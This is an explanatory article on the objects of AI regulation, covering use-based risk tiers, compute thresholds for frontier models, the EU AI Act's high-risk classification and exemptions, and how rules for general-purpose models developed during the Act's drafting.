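# Use-based risk tiers and frontier-model categories as the object of AI regulation

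## What an AI law can apply to: uses, models or companies

The object of regulation in a law on artificial intelligence (AI) is what the law attaches its duties to. Legislators have mostly chosen a use of AI (such as ranking job applicants), an AI model with some technical property, or a company above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both uses and models. In California and New York, laws on the most advanced models start with how much computation went into a model and add a test of company size.

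The choice matters because people the developer never meets can use one model for thousands of purposes. The same model may draft emails, screen tenants and help a criminal write malicious software. A rule about tenant screening does not cover the malicious software, and the landlord has no duty under a rule about the model.

### Model and system

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define an AI model as trained parameters and their architecture. The parameters, also called weights, are a very large set of numbers, and the architecture fixes how a computer combines them. An AI system is the product around the model, and they define it as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. The standing instructions that an operator writes for a chatbot therefore belong to the system, as does a database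 that the chatbot searches before answering. A small set of extra weights that specialises the model is part of the model. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are harder to classify, since some contain trained parameters of their own.

Similarly, under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, a model is not a system on its own and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reasons that an AI agent, software that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks, usually falls under the definitions of both model and system because it typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface.

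Companies and courts have already had to address where a model ends and the rest of a system begins. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the system had drawn the material out. Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, told regulators that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues concede that privacy laws mostly explain the difference.

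### One product from training to use

In a hypothetical case, a developer, Alder, trains a general-purpose language model. A software firm, Birch, adapts the model and builds a recruitment tool around it. A hospital buys the tool to rank applicants for nursing jobs, and a nurse applies.

A law can apply to a model before it exists. Alder has to reserve its computers well before training, so it knows roughly how large the training run will be. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which build on this, a developer that expects to cross the AI Act's threshold must notify the Commission, before training ends if necessary.

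After training, Alder may use the model in-house for a while, when most of the Act's duties for models do not yet apply. They begin when Alder places the model on the market and so becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time. Offering it for download or through paid access over the internet counts.

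The law can also apply to Birch's work. If Birch retrains the model heavily, the European Commission treats it as the provider of a new model. The threshold is roughly a third of the computation used to train the original, and few modifications come near that. Either way, Birch is the provider of a system, and it defines what the Act calls the intended purpose, which is the use Birch describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The nurse is affected by the result but had no part in any of this.

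Nobody along the chain knows everything a regulator would need to know. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how the knowledge is divided. Developers know the limits and known failure modes of their models but not what customers will do with them. Firms in Birch's position, which Reed and colleagues call deployers although the Act does not, are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own use best but may never hear of defects found further up the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that a law which places every duty on one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The choice of what to regulate therefore also determines who must obtain the information they lack.

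### Three objects, three older kinds of law

Use-based rules resemble the law on medical devices. A manufacturer states what its device is for, and that purpose determines which requirements apply. A wristband sold for counting steps faces far lighter rules than one sold for detecting an irregular heartbeat, even if the sensors are identical. Under a use-based rule, Birch and the hospital have the legal duties because their tool ranks job applicants, and Alder may have none.

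Model-based rules look more like drug approval, where the requirements apply to a particular product regardless of the firm's size. Alder would have duties for its large model, however customers used it, but none for a smaller model below the threshold.

Company-based rules most closely resemble the supervision of large banks. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which favours this approach for the most advanced AI, contrasts banks with drug makers. A medicine does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. The paper's sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. If Alder spent that much, its duties could extend to how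 it vets staff and guards trade secrets. A small firm with an equally strong model would have none of these duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute could use a property of a model to decide which companies it covers, and then regulate the conduct of the whole company. Many real laws are mixed in this way, so it helps to distinguish what triggers a law from what it requires.

### Training compute

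The property model-based laws use most often is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

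For a large language model the standard estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

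Suppose Alder's model has 200 billion parameters and Alder trains it on 10 trillion tokens. Then C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. Training would take about thirteen weeks on 10,000 A100 chips running at half their peak speed.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so P counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. If only 20 billion of Alder's 200 billion parameters were active, the estimate would drop to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well under both thresholds, though the model would take up the same disk space.

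Among dense models, a larger model can also take less compute to train than a smaller one. In the European Commission guidelines' worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one more than six times as large took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the larger one on 3.3 trillion.

### Proxies and their two kinds of error

Compute is harmless in itself, but legislators use it as a proxy for risk, which they cannot measure directly, much as they use a minimum driving age as a proxy for maturity. Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is a poor trigger for regulation, but they do not object to proxies in general and note that the law often uses them. Compute is attractive largely because it is convenient. Heim and Koessler observe that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that the calculation takes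 few resources, and that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. How well compute tracks risk is disputed.

Every law that relies on a proxy for risk is over-inclusive, because it covers some things that do not pose the risk, and under-inclusive, because it misses some that do. A minimum driving age, for example, keeps careful fifteen-year-olds off the road but lets reckless forty-year-olds drive.

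Compute thresholds in AI law can cover narrow models and miss capable ones. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission first checks whether it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both criteria although it does only one thing, so the Commission makes an exception for narrow models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many of the leading models of its day at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

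Heim and Koessler expect a low compute threshold to cover too many models and a high one too few, and nobody knows the risks at each level well enough to say where the best threshold lies. Covering too many models also does harm, because small firms carry burdens that protect no one and a regulator with few technical staff spreads those staff across models that do not need watching.

Thresholds also change how people behave. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops on frontier AI held in the summer of 2023, compare compute thresholds with the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000. Customers who wanted to avoid attention split large sums into smaller ones. A developer facing strict duties above a compute threshold would have the same reason to count its compute in a way that keeps the total below it.

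### The 2023 definition of frontier AI

The frontier model as a regulatory category goes back to a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier AI models as very advanced foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" grave enough to put public safety at serious risk. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would cover.

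Anderljung and colleagues used "could" in their definition because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, such as a drug-discovery system that proposed over 40,000 candidate molecules, some of them known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for poisons. They thought more targeted laws would suit such systems, since a person who deliberately builds one is easier to hold liable. They suggested identifying frontier models initially by a very large amount of training compute, which a footnote put at 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than any model had used by then. A US executive order adopted the same number in October 2023. Anderljung and colleagues themselves considered their definition too imprecise for regulatory use.

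Their first reason for wanting rules before deployment is that new abilities can appear during training without anyone noticing, and users discover more after release by adding tools or retraining the model. Rules for a short list of sensitive sectors will therefore miss users whom nobody predicted. Safeguards against misuse are unreliable as well, because people keep finding ways around them. Models can also spread quickly. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished copy cost very little. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on public websites within a week.

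A law that starts at release may start too late, because thieves can take a model before then. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that developers test models on outside workers and use them internally long before launch, which blurs the boundary between development and deployment. The paper compares a licence to deploy with the approval of a medicine, and a licence to develop with the special certificate that US law requires for test flights of experimental aircraft. It is cautious about both, and says licensing would suit only the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of the time.

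Part of this argument rests on the claim that abilities can emerge suddenly as models grow, which other researchers dispute. The point about theft does not depend on that claim, because a stolen model cannot be recalled whether its abilities emerged suddenly or gradually.

The word "frontier" remains ambiguous. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current cutting edge, which change every few months, from models above some fixed level of risk, whose number only grows. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) uses the word in the first sense and counts seven such models in May 2026. Under a statute with a fixed compute threshold, however, a model that exceeds the threshold still legally counts as a frontier model long after better ones have overtaken it.

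A legislature's choice of what to regulate can be examined by asking what triggers the law, who bears the duty, what falls outside the law, and what anyone did about that gap. Under the bank-reporting rule, a cash transaction above $10,000 triggers a report, which the bank must file. A large sum broken into small instalments fell outside the rule, so a 1986 statute made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report.

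## The EU AI Act's risk tiers, which classify AI by its intended use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the systems it had in mind did one job, such as matching faces, scoring loan applicants or marking exams, and the Commission sorted them by that job. It proposed to ban a few uses, set strict requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses, require transparency about some others and impose no new duties on the rest. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, spent about three years amending the text and added a chapter on general-purpose models, but they kept this structure. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

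### The tiers

Article 5 bans nine practices outright, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring, scraping the internet for photographs to build facial-recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on tools that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, took effect in December 2026.

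High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet certain requirements before selling them. A provider must run a risk-management process, check its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, build in ways for people to oversee the system, and assess whether the system meets these requirements. The provider makes that assessment itself for most uses on the Act's list, with biometrics the main exception. The deployer has fewer duties, such as following the instructions and putting a competent person in charge of oversight.

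A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists older EU safety laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system falls into the high-risk tier if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would put people or property at risk. Software that helps guide a surgical robot is a typical high-risk system of this kind.

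A system can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Belonging to an area is not enough, since the annex names particular uses within each one.

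Article 50 adds transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are using emotion recognition on them. A high-risk system that talks to people must meet both these duties and the high-risk ones, so the usual pyramid diagram of the Act, which puts the transparency duties in a layer below high-risk systems, is slightly misleading.

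The Act places almost no duties on firms for all other AI systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games. They must still take some steps to help their staff understand AI, and other laws, such as data protection law, continue to apply.

### How a provider classifies a system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the classification procedure and apply it to dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

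Birch, the hypothetical firm that built a recruitment tool on Alder's language model, would first check that its product meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes some ordinary software. It would then identify the tool's intended purpose. Classification happens before sale, so it does not matter whether any customer has used the tool for that purpose yet. Birch cannot leave the high-risk tier just by promising that a person will make the final decision, because human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not change the tool's purpose.

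If Article 5 bans the purpose, the analysis stops there. Otherwise Birch checks Annex I and then Annex III. The employment entry in Annex III covers recruitment and selection, in particular targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers Birch's tool.

Under the 2021 proposal that would have been the end of the matter. During the negotiations, however, legislators added Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions:

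- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group that each pupil wants to join.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
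- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a claim for benefits.

A system that meets the conditions for exemption faces no further test of how dangerous it is, and the European Commission accepts that it may still carry some risk. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. The exemption depends on whether the system's output materially influences a decision about someone. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders qualifies. If it also labels some of them "less useful", it no longer qualifies, because the label could affect the outcome.

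A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data-protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. This rule can apply even when the people profiled are not the ones the decision concerns. In one of the Commission's examples, software compares hiring decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies, which would ordinarily qualify for the exemption because it detects patterns. But the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

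Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Those that claim it must write down their reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system. The Commission applies the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

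### One language model in three products

Suppose Birch uses Alder's model in an advert writer, a ranking tool and a customer chatbot.

The advert-writing tool turns a human recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into readable text. The European Commission regards this as a narrow procedural task, so Birch can claim the exemption. Birch loses the exemption if the model determines which qualifications the job needs, because those requirements affect who gets hired, and a model that draws on past recruitment may repeat past discrimination. A version that selects which social-media users see the advert is also high-risk, since people who never hear of a vacancy cannot apply for it.

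The ranking tool compares CVs with the job description and gives recruiters a shortlist. It is high-risk even though recruiters may overrule it, because its scores are a main input to their decision. It also evaluates applicants from their personal data, which is profiling, so it cannot be exempted. A product that used the same model to compare the same CV with the same vacancy, but advised the applicant on improving the CV, would fall outside the high-risk list, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees the result.

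The chatbot answers a furniture shop's customers when they ask about deliveries. This use is not listed in Annex III, so Birch only has to make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine, and to mark the text the model generates. If the chatbot also took phone calls and inferred from a caller's voice that the caller was angry, it would be an emotion-recognition system and therefore high-risk. If the shop used the same function on its own call-centre staff, it would break the Article 5 ban, unless it had medical or safety reasons. Inferring a customer's mood from the words of a typed message is neither high-risk nor banned on this ground, because the words, unlike the rhythm of the customer's typing, are not biometric data.

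Alder's model could be the same file in every one of these products.

### When a buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital bought Birch's customer chatbot and set it to rank nurses, the hospital would replace Birch as the provider of that particular system.

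The hospital would then need information that only Birch has. Since its amendment in 2026, Article 25 has listed what Birch must provide: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, the known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But Birch owes the hospital none of this if it clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. The rule is fair to Birch, which should not have to support a use it ruled out. But it leaves the hospital with duties it probably cannot fulfil, so the hospital's realistic options are to buy a tool designed for recruitment or rank the applicants by hand.

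Classification is harder when a manager pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five, because a single employee's prompt may not change the system's intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The case for classifying by use

The main argument for this design is that it places legal duties on the uses where AI can do harm. The European Commission justifies the employment entry on the grounds that recruitment is the main way into work and that employers have more power and information than applicants. Those facts are the same whether the software contains a huge language model or a small statistical one. Similarly, a credit-scoring model simple enough to train on a laptop, which no compute threshold would cover, can still lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage.

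The design also places many duties on firms that know the setting better than a model's developer does. Birch knows what kind of jobs its tool is for, and the hospital knows who reads the rankings and how much those readers trust them.

Supporters can also point out that the Act leaves many uses of AI alone. The Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk, and even within the eight areas, the Act lists only some uses as high-risk. A program that schedules job interviews, acknowledges applications or checks a lawyer's registration number can claim the exemption. A firm selling such a program must document its claim and register the product, but it avoids the other high-risk requirements.

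Classifying AI by intended use requires many judgements about which uses belong in which tier. The draft guidance on Annex III alone runs to almost 150 pages, and much of it depends on how phrases such as "materially influence" are interpreted. Providers make the first judgement about their own products, and they save money if they decide a product is not high-risk. Registration and fines may be enough to keep them honest, but there is no enforcement record yet because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

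### What the tiers leave out

Intended purpose is hard to use as a test for a product that can do almost anything. The tiers apply only to AI systems, so Alder's model has no tier on its own, and the Act covers it in a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Once Alder builds the model into a chatbot, the chatbot is a system, and somebody has to specify its intended purpose to determine its tier.

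The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents its system as generally useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding CV sorting in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot doing it. Providers of general chatbots would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements or rule out the listed uses in all their materials. Most will presumably rule them out, which costs far less. Article 25 could then shift responsibility to customers who ignore the exclusion, and they are often the least able to test a model.

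The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so misuse cannot by itself put a system on the Annex III list. A chatbot sold for office work stays out of the high-risk tier even if criminals use it extensively to write malicious software, and those criminals are very unlikely to register as providers.

Annex III is an exhaustive list, and some of the uses it covers closely resemble uses it leaves out. It includes pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance, and assessing a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. Software that an accounting firm uses to look for money laundering is outside the law-enforcement entry, because the firm is meeting its own legal obligations and not acting for the police. A landlord's program that ranks tenants by their references also appears to be unlisted, although one that scores their credit would be high-risk.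 Legislators left out many of these uses on purpose, but they could not have decided whether to include uses that did not exist when they wrote the list.

Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exclusion exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and it does not imply that these systems are low-risk. Software that selects missile targets therefore has no tier, even though the Act classifies software that selects applicants for a nursing course as high-risk. If a product has both military and civilian purposes, the Act still covers its civilian use.

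The Act also excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. It excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exclusions are meant to protect science and early experiments from product rules. As a result, the tiers place few limits on what a developer does in its own laboratory, even if the system it is developing would be high-risk once released.

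### The power to extend the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It must review the list every year. Under Article 7, a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not reduce overall protection, and it can change the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption.

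The Commission might be able to add the tenant-ranking program to the high-risk list if it could show that renting a home counts as an essential private service and that the risk is high enough. It cannot add a use that fits none of the eight areas, however dangerous that use is. Creating a ninth area or banning another practice under Article 5 requires an ordinary amendment by Parliament and the Council.

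### Missing standards and the deferral

The Act's broad requirements for high-risk systems call for suitable accuracy and good data without setting numerical targets. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply.

Most of those standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, which its research service updated in October 2026, describes the delays. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on how providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on classification, which the Act required by 2 February 2026. It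 published the draft on 19 May.

The EU responded by postponing the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and states that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

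| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on sexual-image tools | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
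| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So in December 2026 the prohibitions and transparency duties apply, but the high-risk requirements, the largest part of the scheme, do not. Some systems will remain exempt from those requirements after 2027. If Birch lawfully sells one copy of its ranking tool before the Act's cut-off date, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

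*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. In Raposo's view, the Act over-regulates and its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and a delay does not fix that.

This criticism is somewhat harsh on the product route, where the European Union did change the classification. Features that only add convenience or improve performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone. Machinery moved out of the Act's main regime and will get equivalent AI requirements under its own safety law. The criticism is fair for the uses in Annex III, where the Regulation kept the four conditions for exemption and the exception for profiling. When the duties begin in December 2027, Birch will still have to distinguish preparing a decision from influencing it,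 and the provider of a general chatbot will still have to say what the chatbot is for.

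## How general-purpose models were added to the EU AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council began drafting such rules in November 2021, and its diplomats had settled their position before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT therefore didn't start this work, though people often credit it with bringing the models into the Act. Its release made the question urgent, and probably also changed what the rules required and why developers had to follow them. A year later, the negotiators agreed on a chapter about general-purpose models.

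### The 2021 proposal

The Commission mentioned pre-trained models in a recital and asked their suppliers to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the firms that build AI systems. Cornelia Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission expected the provider of a high-risk system to obtain whatever information it needed from its suppliers.

That expectation is reasonable for a narrow model, the kind the Commission mostly had in mind. A firm that orders an image classifier can tell the supplier what data to use, or train the classifier itself. Birch has no such influence over the language model behind its recruitment tool, because Alder trained the model before Birch became a customer and may have thousands of other customers. Under the proposal, Birch nevertheless had all the duties of a high-risk provider, while Alder was only expected to cooperate.

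### Slovenia excludes general-purpose systems

Slovenia held the six-month rotating chair of the Council of the EU in late 2021 and so drafted its compromises. In the Council's *Progress report* (2021), Slovenia noted that a company might build general-purpose technology into another system, leaving the technology's supplier with little or no influence over whether that system complied with the Act. Several member states added that the boundaries between firms in an AI supply chain are often unclear, so the Act might need to divide the duties differently.

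The Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU proposed exempting suppliers of general-purpose systems. Its *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, treated these systems as having no intended purpose, and selling or using one would not in itself trigger any duty under the Act. A company that marketed such a system for a particular purpose, or built it into a product that the Act covered, would become the provider of the resulting system. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes this as excluding general-purpose systems from the Act altogether. That is accurate for suppliers, but the duties would apply once somebody gave the system a regulated purpose.

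The exemption follows from classifying AI by its intended purpose, since a product without an intended purpose has no risk tier. But the exemption left Birch responsible for training data it had never seen, and Alder still only had to cooperate.

### France applies high-risk duties to possible uses

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the rule. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced the Slovenian article with duties on the provider of any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The provider would have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. France left out the requirements for logging and human oversight, which depend more on how a customer sets up the system.

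Alder would also have had to give Birch the information Birch needed to comply. These duties would have applied even if Alder supplied only a pre-trained model and its customers trained it further. So the Council was considering substantial duties for developers of general-purpose AI more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

The high-risk requirements all referred to a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose system did not have. France therefore added a rule that providers should read "intended purpose" as any possible high-risk use. This rule was the draft's main weakness, because a language model can rank job applicants, mark exams, assess asylum claims and help judges research the law. Alder would have had to manage the risks of all these uses, even if its customers only used the model to write adverts. Data that suits one use may be wrong for another, so it is unclear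 what full compliance would have involved.

The French draft exempted micro, small and medium-sized companies from these duties, however capable their systems were. Larger providers were exempt if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses. They had to rule these out in good faith, and the exemption did not apply if they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

The definition was also broad. It covered systems that the provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition and translation, so a program that could only transcribe speech would probably have counted as general-purpose.

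### The Council's position of December 2022

The Czech Republic, the next chair, kept the French structure but postponed deciding how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the requirements would apply to these systems only after the Commission had adopted implementing acts, which are detailed rules it makes under the member states' supervision. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act's entry into force to decide how to adapt each requirement. Earlier Czech drafts contained the same plan, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*.

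The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT was released, and ministers formally adopted it on 6 December. The Council's rules on general-purpose AI therefore cannot have been a response to ChatGPT.

The German digital industry association Bitkom (2022) objected to leaving such a central question to the EU's administration, because the effects on companies could be large. According to Kutterer, the postponement helped the Council avoid a clash between member states whose views were diverging. It also meant that nobody yet knew what developers would have to do.

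The Council kept the exemption for providers that ruled out all high-risk uses, and Kutterer concludes that model providers could have avoided regulation by excluding those uses in their usage policies. This is less certain because the exclusion had to be made in good faith, and the provider of a popular chatbot has good reason to expect that some customers will ignore its policies. Depending on how strictly the good-faith condition was read, the exemption could have covered almost all such providers or almost none.

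Even under the strict reading, the duties would have covered only the uses on the high-risk list, so Alder would not have had to consider whether its model could help someone write malicious software or make a weapon.

### The Parliament's article on foundation models

By January 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and Kutterer notes that no consumer software had ever grown so fast. The Parliament had worked more slowly than the Council, so its members could still respond to ChatGPT. They had expected their committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but the committees did not adopt a text until 11 May.

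Some researchers wanted the Parliament to go further than the Council. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, published a brief signed by more than fifty experts and institutions. They argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own, that the law should address these risks during development as well as in the final application, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

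The Parliament's text added a category for foundation models, a term that Stanford researchers had coined in 2021. The definition, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), required among other things that the model be designed for general output. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers.

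Article 28b of the European Parliament's text listed the duties. Before release, the provider of a foundation model would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- check its data sources for suitability and bias
- test the model with the help of independent experts
- give firms further down the chain the documentation they need to comply with the Act
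- register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative models would also have to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The duties would apply whether the provider sold the model on its own, built it into a product or released it as open source, and providers that ruled out high-risk uses would not be exempt.

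This changed why a developer had duties. Alder had them under the Council's text because someone might use its system to rank job applicants, but under the Parliament's text because it had trained a foundation model. In a recital, the Parliament justified this by pointing out that downstream firms have no control over how such a model is developed, which leaves them in a weaker position. It added that the new duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems.

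The drafts only partly support the usual account that ChatGPT brought general-purpose models into the Act. Before its release, the Council had already proposed duties for developers, but it tied them to high-risk uses and left the details for later. After the release, the Parliament made the model itself the object of regulation, wrote the duties into the law and also addressed illegal content and copyright. ChatGPT's influence is hard to separate from that of other events in those months. Kutterer also mentions warnings from prominent AI researchers, research suggesting that larger models could gain abilities unpredictably, and fast-moving international talks on AI governance.

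The main problem with Article 28b was that it made no distinction by size or capability. A small laboratory releasing a modest open-source model would have had nearly the same duties as OpenAI. Some requirements also depended on immature science. For example, providers would have had to achieve "appropriate levels" of interpretability and predictability, although the European Parliament itself acknowledged that methods for outside audits were still under development.

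### The dispute over tiers

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The first took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after the Parliament's vote. By the autumn, the negotiators were discussing whether the Act should sort general-purpose AI models into tiers, with stricter duties for the most capable.

In September 2023 the think tank The Future Society published a detailed proposal for doing this, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*. It separates models from the generative systems that other firms build on them. The most advanced models would have the full set of duties, other general-purpose models fewer, and generative systems the fewest. The Future Society counted about 10 providers in the top tier, about 14 in the middle one and more than 400 in the lowest. It argued that the generality of a model's abilities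 predicts its risk quite well, and that regulators could use training compute as a proxy until better measures exist.

The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (17 October 2023) outlined a possible compromise from Spain, which then chaired the Council. All providers of foundation models would have to document and evaluate their models and inform the firms that built on them. "Very capable" models would also need a risk assessment, tests by approved outside experts and regular compliance checks. The outline added similar duties for general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, because wide adoption might create risks of its own. It also kept the Council's older concern with high-risk uses by requiring providers to state whether customers could use their systems for such purposes.

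Google opposed the tiers. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, from October 2023, it argued that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI only when someone deploys it in a high-risk application, and that voluntary codes could deal with the most advanced models.

Google's main technical argument was that compute does not measure risk. If two developers train models with the same amount of compute, but only one checks its data carefully and keeps testing for safety, the models are not equally safe. Google added that compute tracks capability only as long as the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and that small models such as Mistral 7B already performed surprisingly well. It thought the number of users was no better a measure of risk, because a system with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions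 in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another system for trivial tasks.

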